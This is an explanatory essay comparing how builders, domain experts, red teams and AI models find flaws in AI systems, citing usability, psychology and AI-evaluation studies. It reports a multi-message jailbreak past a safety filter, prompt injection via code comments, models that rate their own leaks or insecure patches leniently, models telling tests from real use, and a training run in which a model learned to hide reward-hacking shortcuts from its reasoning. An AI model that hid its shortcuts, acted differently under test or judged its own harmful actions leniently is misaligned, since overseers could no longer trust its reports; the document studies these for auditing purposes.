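# Who finds flaws in AI systems: builders, domain experts and outsiders compared

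## What counts as finding a flaw, and who looks for them

Auditing an AI system means examining it, along with the code, data and working habits behind it, to find flaws. The engineers who built the system test it before release. Their employer may also hire security specialists to attack it, ask physicians or biologists to check its answers, pay strangers who report faults, and read users' complaints. AI models now do some of the reviewing too. Nobody can afford all of these reviewers for every system, so companies and regulators need to know which reviewers find which flaws.

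An invented case shows why that question has no single answer. A hospital group releases a chatbot that answers patients' questions about their medicines. It has four flaws:

- The retrieval code, which looks up entries in a drug handbook and passes them to the language model, drops the second page of any long entry.
- The safety filter blocks questions about overdoses, but lets them through when the user spreads the question over several messages.
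- For patients with a rare enzyme deficiency, the chatbot recommends the standard dose of a drug that their bodies break down too slowly.
- When patients with sickle cell disease ask about pain relief, the answer hints that they are addicts looking for a supply.

Who is the better auditor depends on the kind of flaw. An engineer reading the code could catch the missing pages in an afternoon. A security specialist would probably try splitting up a forbidden question within the first hour, having seen the trick work elsewhere. The wrong dose looks fine to both of them, but a pharmacist who knows the deficiency would spot it immediately. All three might read the fourth answer as cautious and a bit stiff, while a sickle cell patient who has heard the same insinuation in an emergency room would recognize it.

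Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, propose dividing the work along these lines. Technical teams would look for weaknesses in the model, policy experts for conflicts with regulation, ethicists for clashes of values and domain specialists for consequences in real use. They give no data to support this proposal. They also criticise testers for concentrating on the model and neglecting the system around it. The missing pages are a good example of what such testers would overlook, because the model works but never receives half of what it needs.

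All four problems are flaws in a broad sense. A flaw is a property of an AI system, its code or its outputs that its makers or users would want corrected if they knew of it. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a common reporting form, defines flaws as conditions or behaviours that allow a breach of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. It uses "incident" only for an event that has already caused harm, loss or a policy violation. The dosing advice is a flaw from the day of release and leads to an incident when a patient follows it. People can disagree about what counts as a flaw under either definition, and the hospital's lawyers, for example, may want to keep the sickle cell answer as it is.

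### Builders, domain experts and outsiders

A builder is a person, team or AI model that made the thing under review. Self-review means builders inspecting their own work. An outsider is anyone who had no part in making it, whether or not the builder pays them. A review is independent only if the reviewer did not make the work and does not answer to its builder. A contractor who hopes for another contract is an outsider whose independence is doubtful. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) describes independence as a spectrum from first-party evaluation (in-house) through second-party (under contract) to third-party (no contract), with grey areas throughout.

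A domain expert is someone trained in the field where the system is used, such as a physician or a biologist, who may not know how AI works. Díaz and Smith (2024), in *What Makes An Expert?*, reviewed 112 machine-learning publications that involved experts or non-experts and found that 51 gave no explicit criterion for who qualified as an expert. In one, the "experts in biology" were three graduate students and an undergraduate. The papers that did give a criterion mostly used a degree, a certificate or a job. These criteria leave out people who know a subject from living with it. Díaz and Smith cite a study in which community members picked up details of gang interactions on Twitter that trained social work students missed.

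Red teams and crowd auditors also look for flaws. A red team is a group asked to expose a system's flaws by trying to make it fail. A crowd auditor is a member of a large group of users or paid non-specialists who report failures. These categories can overlap with the others. A physician who wrote a chatbot's dosing rules is both a domain expert and a builder, and anyone can be part of a red team.

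The overlap matters because each label combines several traits that could explain a group's results. Builders know the system and have a motive to ship it. They also usually have wide access, meaning what an auditor may see and use, from outputs alone up to the model's internals, logs and staff. Outside physicians bring subject knowledge and often independence, but little access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside checks on the leading AI companies, treats access and independence as separate traits that tend not to occur together. Company statements draw on insider access but lack credibility, while third parties may be free of conflicts of interest but see too little to assess the risk. If a company's own team finds more flaws than a visiting team, the reason could be its skill or the visitors' lack of access to logs.

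Usability research, which studies how well people can use software, faced this problem decades ago. *Damaged Merchandise?* (Gray and Salzman, 1998) critiqued five influential experiments that compared ways of finding usability problems. In one of them (Jeffries and colleagues, 1991), four groups examined the same Hewlett-Packard interface. Four usability specialists inspected it separately, at their own pace, over two weeks. Two teams of three software engineers used more structured methods, apparently in one sitting each. Six ordinary PC users used it under observation. The specialists found the most problems, including more of the serious ones.

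That result seems to favor specialists, but they also used a different method, had far more time and worked separately as four evaluators, while each group of engineers worked as one team. Two engineers on one team had already spent 40 and 20 hours with the product, which no one in the other groups had. With three to six people per group, one unusually good or bad participant (a "Wildcard" in Gray and Salzman's term) can decide the result. The experiment doesn't show which of these differences produced the gap.

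### The four steps of finding

Splitting "finding" into steps clears up part of the confusion. Someone has to think of the test, trigger the failure, recognise it as a failure, and explain it well enough for somebody to fix it.

The hard part of finding the dosing flaw is thinking to ask about the enzyme deficiency. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025), a paper on what AI red teams can learn from those in computer security, makes the general point that it is often unclear how to look for failures that emerge only in rare situations.

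A tester may have to repeat a prompt many times to provoke a failure, because language models do not give the same answer every time. If the bad answer appears in 2% of runs, a tester who asks once has a 2% chance of seeing it, and one who asks 50 times has a chance of 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. For this reason Longpre and Appel want flaw reports to state how often the bad output appears. Models can also behave differently under test, which ordinary software does not usually do. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. If a model behaves well only under test, a tester who looks for the right flaw can still miss it.

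Attempts to find flaws often fail at recognition. The engineer may have the wrong dose on the screen and not notice the error. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this step for jailbreaking, the practice of getting a model to comply with requests it should refuse. The paper separates the true criterion of success, which can be pictured as an expert's ruling on whether a response breaks the policy, from the judge, the person or program that rules in practice. The judge may be as crude as a search for certain words. A judge built to spot compliance with harmful requests would miss the error in the chatbot's dosing advice, since the patient asked a legitimate question and got a polite reply.

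Whether a finding leads to a fix depends on how well the flaw can be explained. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* points out that common flaws in ordinary software tend to come from isolated mistakes, such as a wrongly set access control, whereas with AI it is often difficult to understand why a particular failure occurred. Developers also told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, its version, the channel through which the user reached it and the location, yet most reporting systems collect only the model's name or leave the rest to free text.

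The steps multiply. The chance that a reviewer finds a flaw and explains it is

P(think of it) × P(provoke it) × P(recognise it) × P(explain it),

where each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. Some made-up figures for the dosing flaw: the pharmacist scores 0.8, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1, which comes to 3.6%. The engineer scores 0.1, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9, or 1.6%. Both look useless. But if the pharmacist thinks up the question and reads the answers while the engineer runs the tests and traces the cause, the product is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, about 58%. This assumes that nothing gets lost when they hand work to each other, which is generous. Still, a study that scores each group alone, on the end result, could miss nearly all of what either has to offer.

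### Measuring success

Four measures come up again and again in comparisons of reviewers:

- The detection rate is the share of the flaws present that a reviewer finds.
- The false alarm rate is the share of a reviewer's reports that turn out not to be flaws. (Signal detection theory divides by the number of harmless things examined instead, but in an audit nobody can count those.)
- Severity is how much harm a flaw would do if it stayed in place.
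- A unique finding is a real flaw that one group reports and no other group does.

Suppose the chatbot has 20 flaws in all, five of them severe, and three groups review it.

| | Builders | Crowd auditors | Pharmacists |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reports filed | 10 | 40 | 8 |
| Real flaws among them | 9 | 10 | 6 |
| Detection rate | 45% | 50% | 30% |
| False alarm rate | 10% | 75% | 25% |
| Severe flaws found | 1 | 1 | 3 |
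| Unique findings | 0 | 2 | 5 |

The crowd files the most reports and finds the most real flaws, but the builders had already found eight of its ten. The hospital has to check 40 crowd reports to learn of two new flaws, and only eight pharmacists' reports to learn of five, including the three severe ones. If it can pay for only one group besides its own builders, it should choose the pharmacists, even though they have the lowest detection rate.

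A group's count of unique findings depends on which other groups took part, so it is a poor measure of that group's skill. The builders had none because the crowd also reported eight of their nine flaws and the pharmacists reported the ninth. Without the crowd, the same work would have given the builders eight unique findings.

Real comparisons are less clear-cut than the table, because someone has to decide which reported problems are real. Gray and Salzman object that most of the experiments they reviewed only counted the problems each method named, which combines hits with false alarms and ignores misses. When one method reports a problem and another does not, the first may have raised a false alarm or the second may have missed a real problem. Gray and Salzman discuss a case in which user tests confirmed 17 of 40 core problems that usability inspectors had named. Jakob Nielsen, who reported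 the figures, argued that the other 23 were real and that the users in the test were the wrong people to reveal them.

He may have been right about some of them. But in 1992 R. W. Bailey and colleagues had tested whether fixing such problems helped users. In one version of their test program, they fixed all 29 problems from an expert inspection. In another, they fixed only two, which they had found by watching people use the original. The version with two fixes improved users' performance, and the version with all 29 did no better. A second experiment, with a graphical interface and 43 inspection problems, had the same result. Both experiments measured only total task time, which would not reveal an annoyance or a rare disaster, so they do not prove that the remaining problems were imaginary. They do suggest that a long list of findings can contain very little that matters to users.

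Deciding whether two reports describe the same problem also takes judgement. In another usability study that Gray and Salzman describe, a cognitive walkthrough (a method of judging the steps of a task as a user would perform them) predicted 18 problems and user testing exposed 37, but only two problems appeared in both sets. The two methods seem to agree much more when the problems are grouped under broad headings such as "trouble with menus". The number of unique findings therefore depends on how finely the researchers compare them.

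Usability researchers also judge evaluations by more than the number of flaws found. Bruun's thesis on usability evaluation in small software companies lists five criteria from related work: thoroughness, validity, reliability, downstream utility and cost effectiveness. Thoroughness is the detection rate, and validity falls as false alarms rise. Downstream utility concerns whether the findings lead to a better product, which hardly any comparison of AI auditors measures.

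### Seeded and natural flaws

Every detection rate in the table depends on knowing that the chatbot has exactly 20 flaws, but nobody knows the total for a real system. Experimenters therefore use seeded flaws, which they plant themselves. For example, they might insert ten bugs into a program, or three wrong doses into a set of transcripts, and count how many each reviewer catches.

Planting known flaws gives a true detection rate and lets experimenters show every group the same material, but they can plant only flaws they can imagine. Reviewers who are given a transcript containing a wrong dose also have the first two steps of finding a flaw done for them, so the study measures whether they recognise the error, not whether they would have thought to ask the question. False alarms are still hard to identify, because a report that matches none of the planted flaws may describe a real one the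 experimenters missed. Marking that report as an error would penalise the reviewer for a correct finding.

Studies of naturally occurring flaws have the opposite strengths. They include flaws of real severity and a real mix of easy and hard cases. Researchers can count reports, have judges confirm them and see who found which flaws alone, but they cannot compute a detection rate because the total number of flaws is unknown. A common compromise is to test reviewers on an old version of a system and use the flaws discovered later as the answer key. That key leaves out flaws nobody has caught, which are the worst result of correlated misses, the tendency of two reviewers to overlook the same flaws more often than they would by chance.

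### How instructions change the result

Two groups testing the same system against the same answer key may still look for different things if their instructions differ. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured how much instructions matter in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. They first reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 with human testers and 190 automated, and found that the instructions differed along thirteen dimensions. Some were little more than a request to make the AI behave badly, while others named one area of risk and defined every subcategory of it.

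They then ran a simulation in which only the instructions varied. They took five real templates, from Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security firm Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each template for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and harm to autonomy) at three levels of detail, which produced 45 sets of instructions. For physical harm, the three levels were the bare category, loss of life, and instructions for making one particular poison. The same attacking model wrote 100 attacks for each set and refined them with a fixed algorithm. The researchers tried every attack on five target models, and 20,812 of the 22,500 attempts gave usable results. A separate model scored every response.

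| Property of the instructions | Share of attacks that succeeded |
| --- | --- |
| Harm named broadly / by subtype / by specific case | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| With / without worked examples | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With / without definitions of harm | 15.1% / 18.7% |

The differences were larger on some models than the averages suggest. On GLM-5.2, a heavily guarded model, attacks succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions named physical harm in general and about 5% of the time when they were more specific, apparently because the explicit requests triggered refusals. Overall, changing the kind of harm named shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, nearly as much as changing the target model (1.31).

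The lower two rows of the table are weaker evidence than the first. Feffer and colleagues assigned the kind of harm and the level of detail, but the worked examples and definitions came with the five templates, so any other feature of those templates could explain the difference. All the verdicts also come from one judge. But the main patterns held when the researchers repeated the work with a proprietary frontier model, first as attacker and then as target.

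No humans took part, and the researchers held participant expertise fixed, so the study gives no evidence on whether physicians find more flaws than engineers do. It does, however, indirectly cast serious doubt on comparisons between such groups. Feffer and colleagues conclude that exercises with different instructions are not comparable, and real exercises seldom give different groups the same instructions. Their review suggests that organisers who recruit specialists tend to write instructions that draw on the specialists' knowledge. Physicians, for example, are asked to look for medical errors, while crowd workers are asked to make the AI misbehave. If the physicians then report more medical errors, their instructions may explain the difference just as well as their medical training.

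## Why builders miss flaws in their own work

People usually give three reasons why builders miss flaws in their own work. Builders test the situations they had in mind, so the ones they never thought of are missing from both the work and the tests. When they reread, they see what they meant to write. They also have a stake in the work being right. Each reason needs its own evidence because each suggests a different remedy. Putting the work aside for two weeks may be enough if the problem is that builders remember the text too well. But if the problem is their stake in the work, a colleague with the same deadline and bonus won't help much.

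### Testing what the author had in mind

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 obeyed a rule, and asked them to find it by proposing other triples. The rule was that the numbers increase. Most students guessed something narrower, such as numbers rising by two, and proposed triples that fitted the guess, such as 8, 10, 12. They heard "yes" every time and announced the wrong rule. Only six students announced the right rule on their first try. Testing a triple they expected to fail, such as 1, 2, 10, would have exposed the mistake.

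Software testers also tend to favour tests that confirm a program works as specified. Salman, Turhan and Vegas (2019), in *A Controlled Experiment on Time Pressure and Confirmation Bias in Functional Software Testing*, had 42 graduate students design tests from a written specification. The students wrote significantly more tests that followed the specification than tests that departed from it, and time pressure made no significant difference. In 1994, Leventhal and colleagues reported the same tendency among testers at every level of experience, though it was weaker in more expert testers and when the specification was more complete.

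The students were testing a program they had not written, so the preference for tests that should pass is not specific to authors. The author's particular handicap is that one false belief can produce both the bug and the tests. The engineer who assumed that every drug handbook entry fits on one page wrote code that drops the second page, and was unlikely to test a long entry for the same reason. A newcomer may prefer confirming tests just as much and still pick a long entry by luck. This argument is plausible, but experiments on confirming tests support only half of it.

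Confirming tests are also often a sensible way to start, as Klayman and Ha argued in 1987, replying to research that Wason began. Failing on ordinary input is a worse problem for a program than failing on strange input.

### Reading what the author meant to write

Daneman and Stainton (1993), in *The Generation Effect in Reading and Proofreading*, found that students caught fewer errors when proofreading their own essays than when proofreading other people's. The difference was smaller when students waited two weeks between writing and proofreading, which suggests that they missed errors because the text was still fresh in their memory.

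Familiarity alone doesn't seem to explain why people miss errors in their own work. In experiments from the 1980s, Betty Ann Levy found that readers who already knew a passage were better at spotting misspellings in it, presumably because they had attention to spare. Having read a text before can therefore help a proofreader, even though having written it makes errors harder to spot. Misspellings are also an easy case, because a reader can see that "tabelt" is wrong without knowing what the author meant. But "one tablet every hour" is an error only if the author meant "every day".

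### A stake in being right

Barry Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976) is the classic experiment on commitment to one's own choices. In it, 240 business students played executives investing in one of two divisions of a company. Some made the first investment themselves and others inherited it. The students then learned how the division had done and allocated another $20 million. Those who had picked the division themselves and seen it do badly gave it about $13 million on average, compared with roughly $9 million in the other conditions. Other studies have not always found the effect. In 1993, Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek found little sign of it in marketing decisions.

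*The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Trouche, Johansson, Hall and Mercier, 2016) describes experiments that are closer to overlooking a bug than doubling down on an investment is. Participants solved reasoning problems and wrote an argument for each answer. They then judged arguments that supposedly came from other people, one of which was actually their own. Among those who did not notice the swap, 56% in one experiment and 58% in the other rejected the argument they had written minutes earlier. They rejected their own bad arguments more often than their good ones, so a general distrust of strangers' arguments does not fully explain the result. Participants could find flaws in their own reasoning once they thought it was someone else's.

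The experiment doesn't show why they failed to catch the flaw initially. Pride would explain it, and so would laziness, because people stop checking their own arguments once they are convinced.

### AI models rating their own work

A language model has no ordinary stake in its work, such as a bonus. If it also judges its own work too leniently, such stakes can't fully explain why builders miss flaws in theirs. This matters in practice because coding agents now routinely write a change and then assess it before anyone else looks at it.

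Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI by changing where the same work appeared in the conversation. In the fresh-context condition, the user presented a piece of code as an unlabelled proposal, and the model rated it on a ten-point scale. In the previous-turn condition, the same code was in the model's earlier reply, and the user then asked for a rating. In the same-turn condition, the model wrote the code and rated it in a single reply.

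For one set of tests they used SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from open-source projects in which automated tests decide whether a patch (a proposed change to the code) works. They chose problems that a weaker model had failed to solve, so that wrong patches would be common and believable. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a rater ranks working patches above broken ones, regardless of the exact scores it gives. It is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one, with ties counting half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

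In a fresh context the AUROC was 0.99, which means the model rated the broken patch above the working one in about one pair in a hundred. The AUROC fell to 0.92 (eight pairs in a hundred) when the patch was in one of the model's earlier turns, and to 0.89 (eleven pairs) when the model wrote and rated the patch in the same reply. These figures appear to be for GPT-5 rating its own patches, not an average over the ten models. The drop came mostly from higher ratings for broken patches, and ratings for working patches rose less.

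The researchers also hid instructions to do something insecure in code comments that looked like notes from the maintainers. They kept only the patches in which the model had followed these instructions, then asked the model whether to accept them. In one setting, the model was five times more likely to approve such a patch when judging it as its own. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but at 0 when the leak was its own previous action. The opposite reversal happened five to ten times less often.

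### Why telling a model it is the author changes little

Khullar and colleagues also varied what they told the model, in a fresh context, about who had written the insecure patch. They said that it had, said that another model had, or didn't mention the author. This hardly affected the ratings, and a given model's averages typically stayed within half a point of each other. The human participants in the disguised-argument experiment, by contrast, changed their verdicts when their belief about the author changed.

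A preference for its own style can't explain the gap, because the model rates identical text in both conditions. Bias toward a named author also seems unlikely, because naming the author has only a weak effect. Placing the code in the model's side of the conversation doesn't seem to be enough either. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated patches by GPT-5 that the researchers had inserted into its own earlier turn, the AUROC stayed at 0.99. In the coding tests, the large effect appeared only when the model had written the code itself and the code was in the model's own turn.

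One possible mechanism is that whatever led the model to write a bad patch is still in the conversation when it rates the patch. If it misread the bug report, it may keep misreading it. The bias would then be similar to the engineer's one-page assumption, where one error affects both the work and the check. Khullar and colleagues do not establish a mechanism, but they describe the earlier output as acting like a commitment.

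The evidence for the remedy is stronger than the evidence for the mechanism. Developers can copy the action and the relevant transcript into a new context and ask for the rating there. This takes more computing than asking a follow-up question, which can reuse work the system has already done on the conversation. Prompts such as "judge this fairly" look less promising. They changed ratings only slightly, although the researchers tried them in fresh contexts, where there was little bias to remove. The researchers did not test whether falsely telling the system "someone else wrote this" would correct a rating in the original conversation.

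Developers usually test a monitor, meaning a model that watches another system's actions for trouble, on a fixed collection of examples, most of which the monitor did not write. A monitor's bias toward its own work mostly disappears on such examples, so it can pass the test and then judge its own actions too leniently in use.

The conversations in these experiments were short and simple, so a long-running agent may behave differently. More reasoning before the rating brought no consistent improvement. The results outside coding are less consistent. For essays that the models had not written, the paper's text reports more shifts in the author's favour than against, but its ranking of the models lists seven of ten as more self-critical. It is safest to rely on the coding result and treat the essay result as undecided.

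Other comparisons suggest that models do not generally favour their own work. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), three AI agents each scored research papers that all three had produced. The strictest and most lenient reviewers differed by 2.8 points on average, much more than any self-favouring. Kimi Code, the most lenient, gave its own papers an average of 5.0 and Claude Code's 6.2. *Style, Not Self* (2026) tested whether models recognise code they have written and found that they mostly pick the longer solution. Across 14 pairings, a model's accuracy correlated at 0.93 with how often its own solution was the longer one. The one clear case of self-preference, Claude Haiku's, did not hold up. An earlier version of the prompt had listed the authors in the same order as the solutions, which let most of the models score 86% to 99% from the order alone. Without a later version,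 those scores would have looked like evidence that models recognise their own code.

### The self-correction blind spot

A model can also fail to react to an error that it has the knowledge to fix. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, isolated this failure by planting the same error in two places. Asked for 1 + 1, a model may find "The answer is 3" at the end of the user's message, and will usually object. If the same words stand at the start of its own reply, it may just stop there. Tsui's measure is

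blind spot = 1 − P(right answer | error in the model's reply) / P(right answer | same error in the user's message).

A value of 0 means the model recovers equally well from both, and 1 means it never recovers from an error in its own reply. The test sets contained 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school mathematics problems with planted reasoning errors, and 448 problems with errors that other language models had actually made.

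The average blind spot across 14 open models, including members of the Llama, Qwen, Phi and DeepSeek families, was 64.5%. All were non-reasoning models or ran with their reasoning mode off. Two closed models did somewhat better, with blind spots of 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot by 89.3% on average. With reasoning off, Qwen3-14B's accuracy rose from 11.7% to 86.8%, slightly above the 84.3% it reached with reasoning on. "Wait" carries no information about arithmetic, so the models must already have been able to fix the error.

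Tsui traces the problem to training examples. People who write model answers leave out their false starts. In five widely used training collections, the median example contained no correction words, such as "wait", "however" or "hold on". In two collections of reasoning traces, the medians were 30 and 170. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 such traces reduced its blind spot by 76%, even though over 98% of the traces were unrelated to mathematics. Reasoning models, which learn from similar material, showed little or no blind spot and sometimes did better with errors in their own replies than with errors from elsewhere.

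The 64.5% comes from planted errors, most of which were not the tested model's own, so it is not the share of its own mistakes that a model overlooks. Tsui also tested models on mistakes they had actually made and not corrected. When the same mistakes came from the user, the models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. The models could therefore have caught at least that share of their own uncorrected mistakes, which is much lower than 64.5%. They may miss the rest wherever those errors appear.

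In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) varied the source of the claim. They put a false statement into a model's working and asked the model to audit it. In the other conditions, they also repeated the statement verbatim, labelled as a user message, calculator output or an entry in the system's memory. They tested 12 combinations of model and task, with 30 problems in each. In ten combinations, the best label raised the rate at which the model named and rejected the false statement by 23 to 93 percentage points. In the other two, where the rate started at 67% and 77%, the gains were too small to be significant.

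| Model, mathematics problems | Error only in its own working | Best outside label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0% | 87% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53% | 93% |
| gpt-oss-20B (reasoning) | 77% | 93% (not significant) |

Part of this gain may have little to do with authorship. Repeating the false statement shows the model where to look, and earlier work cited by Chen and colleagues found that models that cannot find an error can often repair it once they know where it is. In a follow-up with one model, setting the statement apart with brackets or tags produced some of the improvement, and the outside label added more. The models also often worked out the right answer without mentioning the error, so the relabelling did more to make them report errors than to improve their final answers. That is still valuable to an auditor, because nobody can fix a flaw that the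 reviewer corrects without reporting it.

These results seem to conflict with the coding experiments, in which models rated another model's patch fairly even when it appeared in their own turn, but the two studies set different tasks. Tsui did not ask the models to check anything and looked at whether they would interrupt themselves, while Khullar and colleagues asked for a score. Reasoning models have largely learned to interrupt themselves, but they may still judge finished work unfairly.

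### How much a fresh session helps

If position in the conversation matters so much, reviewing the work in a new session should find more flaws. Song (2026) tested this in *Cross-Context Review*, using Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 pieces of work (code, technical documents and presentation scripts) with 150 planted errors, including a calendar function that counted Saturdays as business days.

| Who reviewed | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
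| --- | --- | --- |
| Same session, once | 28.3% | 73.8% |
| Same session, second look | 22.7% | 79.0% |
| New session, work only | 27.1% | 68.5% |
| New session, work and original request | 21.8% | 72.6% |

Reviewing in a new session clearly beat a second review in the old session on a score that combines the two rates, but it did not reliably beat a single self-review (p = 0.26). This is disappointing for the simple remedy of starting a new session, although the errors were planted, and the coding experiments would predict the least bias for errors of that kind.

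This evidence is also weak. The same-session reviews were in Korean and the new-session ones in English, and a program matched both against a Korean answer key. Song excluded one of the three same-session runs after finding that 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the results file, so they might not have been the model's output. With that run included, the new session would have done significantly better.

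Claude drafted the paper, and a separate session then found 15 errors, two of them critical mismatches between the abstract and the tables. Another session found that seven of the 15 references had invented or incorrect author names, which the earlier review had passed. The first published version still claimed that the new session ranked first in all three runs, when it had done so in only one. Song caught this error, the most consequential of them, only later, while reusing the records for other work.

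### What builders know and can see

Disciplined self-review does remove many flaws. The best data come from the Personal Software Process, Watts Humphrey's method, in which programmers check their own designs and code against a checklist before testing and log every defect. *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) analysed two sets of these records, covering 371 and 246 programs. Programmers who reviewed 200 lines an hour or fewer found nearly two-thirds of the defects in their designs and more than half of those in their code. Review speed still mattered after the analysis controlled for programmers' ability.

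Those rates count only defects that somebody eventually found, so the true rates are lower. The programmers also kept the records themselves, and when Johnson and Disney checked the logs of one class in the late 1990s, they found more than 1,500 errors. Even so, a check that catches around half of the known defects before anyone else reviews the code is still useful. It is a good first check, but it needs to be followed by review from a second person or model.

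Builders also know what the system should do. For example, counting Saturdays as business days is a bug only if the client doesn't work Saturdays, and an outsider may have to ask. But it is unclear how much this knowledge helps reviewers find errors. In Song's experiment, the new session that also saw the original request found fewer errors than the one that saw only the work, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057). A reviewer who knows the request may check whether the work answers it and neglect to check whether the work is correct.

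Access to the development process is a stronger advantage. In October 2026 Google described a flaw that would have been very hard to find without it. Developers often train models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a grading system rewards good results. Models sometimes earn the reward through shortcuts, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. Google penalised such shortcuts. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) explains that in one training run the penalty accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

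According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while features of its solutions associated with cheating became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty had taught the model not to mention them. The run was small and did not feed into any production model.

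An outsider with only the finished model would have seen little talk of cheating in its reasoning and probably taken that as good news. A careful one might have inspected the solutions and noticed shortcuts that the reasoning never mentioned. But the outsider would have needed earlier versions of the model, the grader's settings and the comparison run to learn that the model had once been more open and why it stopped. Google had all three. Google also made the mistake and chose to publish it, so the case doesn't show how often builders look for such mistakes, or how often they find them and say nothing. OpenAI's staff had every kind of access in April 2025 and still released the version of GPT-4o that flattered its users.

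## Code review by someone other than the author

At most software companies, a colleague reads each change before it goes into the product, comments on it, and approves it or sends it back. The colleague usually sees the changed lines, a short description and perhaps some test results, but not what the author meant the code to do or which of its oddities are deliberate. This is partly an advantage, because a reviewer who never assumed that every drug handbook entry fits on one page may ask what happens to the long ones. But if a function reads only the first page, the reviewer can't tell from the code alone whether the author forgot the second page or skipped it on purpose, perhaps because it lists only manufacturers.

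### Inspections at IBM

*Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes the best-known early form of independent review, a method used at IBM. A typical team had four members: the designer, the coder, a tester and a moderator, who preferably came from an unrelated project. The author attended the meeting but did not run it. When the team inspected a design, the coder usually explained every branch of it aloud in his own words, so a misunderstanding between designer and coder could be found before anyone wrote code. The written specifications had to be on hand, and any departure from them counted as an error. The team only looked for errors and left fixing them for later.

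At the insurer Aetna, inspections of a 4,439-statement program found 38 errors per thousand statements. Later testing found eight more per thousand, and none appeared in six months of use, so the inspections had caught 82% of the known errors. In one systems programming case, the share was about two-thirds. Like the programmers' own records in the previous section, these figures leave out errors that nobody found.

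Fagan also compared inspections with walk-throughs, meetings in which the designer or coder presents the work and leads the discussion. In later tests, the inspected code had 38% fewer errors per thousand lines. But inspections also had trained moderators, checklists of common errors and a follow-up on every fix, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from the author no longer leading the discussion.

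Several later studies concluded that reviewers probably didn't need to meet, and a 1997 survey of the literature found that review meetings delayed projects by about two weeks on average. Reviewers today mostly read code alone, often without the author or a specification at hand.

### What human reviewers look for

In 2013, researchers hired 30 developers to review by hand a small web application with seven known security holes of three familiar kinds (cross-site scripting, cross-site request forgery and SQL injection). No developer found all seven. More experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate or effective, and those who reported more real holes also tended to report more false ones. Reviewers' results may therefore differ partly because some report suspicions more readily than others.

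Code reviewers are much more likely to find security flaws when they are told to look for them. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) surveyed about 180 developers, most of whom worked on security-sensitive software. When asked what they focus on in a review, only nine mentioned security. Once the survey had raised the subject, 111 said they always consider it. In *Less is More* (2022), an experiment with about 150 developers, 3% of reviewers with no special instructions found one of the two vulnerabilities in the code and 21% found the other. Among those told to look for security problems, some of whom also had a checklist, about 46% found the first and 62% found the second.

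However, instructions can't supply missing knowledge. In a related experiment on code that didn't check its input properly, 60 participants still couldn't find the vulnerability after the researchers warned them about it.

### One model reviewing another's code

Developers now often have one AI agent write a change and another review it. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, tested every pairing of Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex GPT-5.5 on 116 programming-contest problems published after both models' training data ended. The reviewer received the problem and the writer's draft, could not run code, and had to return either the draft or a corrected version. Hidden tests determined whether the returned program worked.

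Each model also reviewed its own drafts in a fresh prompt that presented the draft as a submitted solution. This should remove most of the self-attribution bias described in the previous section.

| Writer and reviewer | Drafts that worked | After review | Failing drafts fixed | Working drafts broken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Codex, reviewed by Claude | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
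| Codex, reviewed by Codex | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| Claude, reviewed by Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |
| Claude, reviewed by Codex | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |

Claude's review raised the success rate of Codex's drafts by 18.1 percentage points, and Codex's own review raised it by 12.9. Both gains were statistically significant. Review by the same model therefore provided most of the benefit. The difference between the two reviewers amounts to six problems, and Xiang and colleagues report no statistical test of it.

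Codex's review lowered the success rate of Claude's drafts by 8.6 percentage points. It changed the outcome on 16 problems, 13 of them for the worse. If the review were equally likely to help or harm, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. The harm is probably real, but after correction for multiple comparisons the p-value is 0.046, only just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

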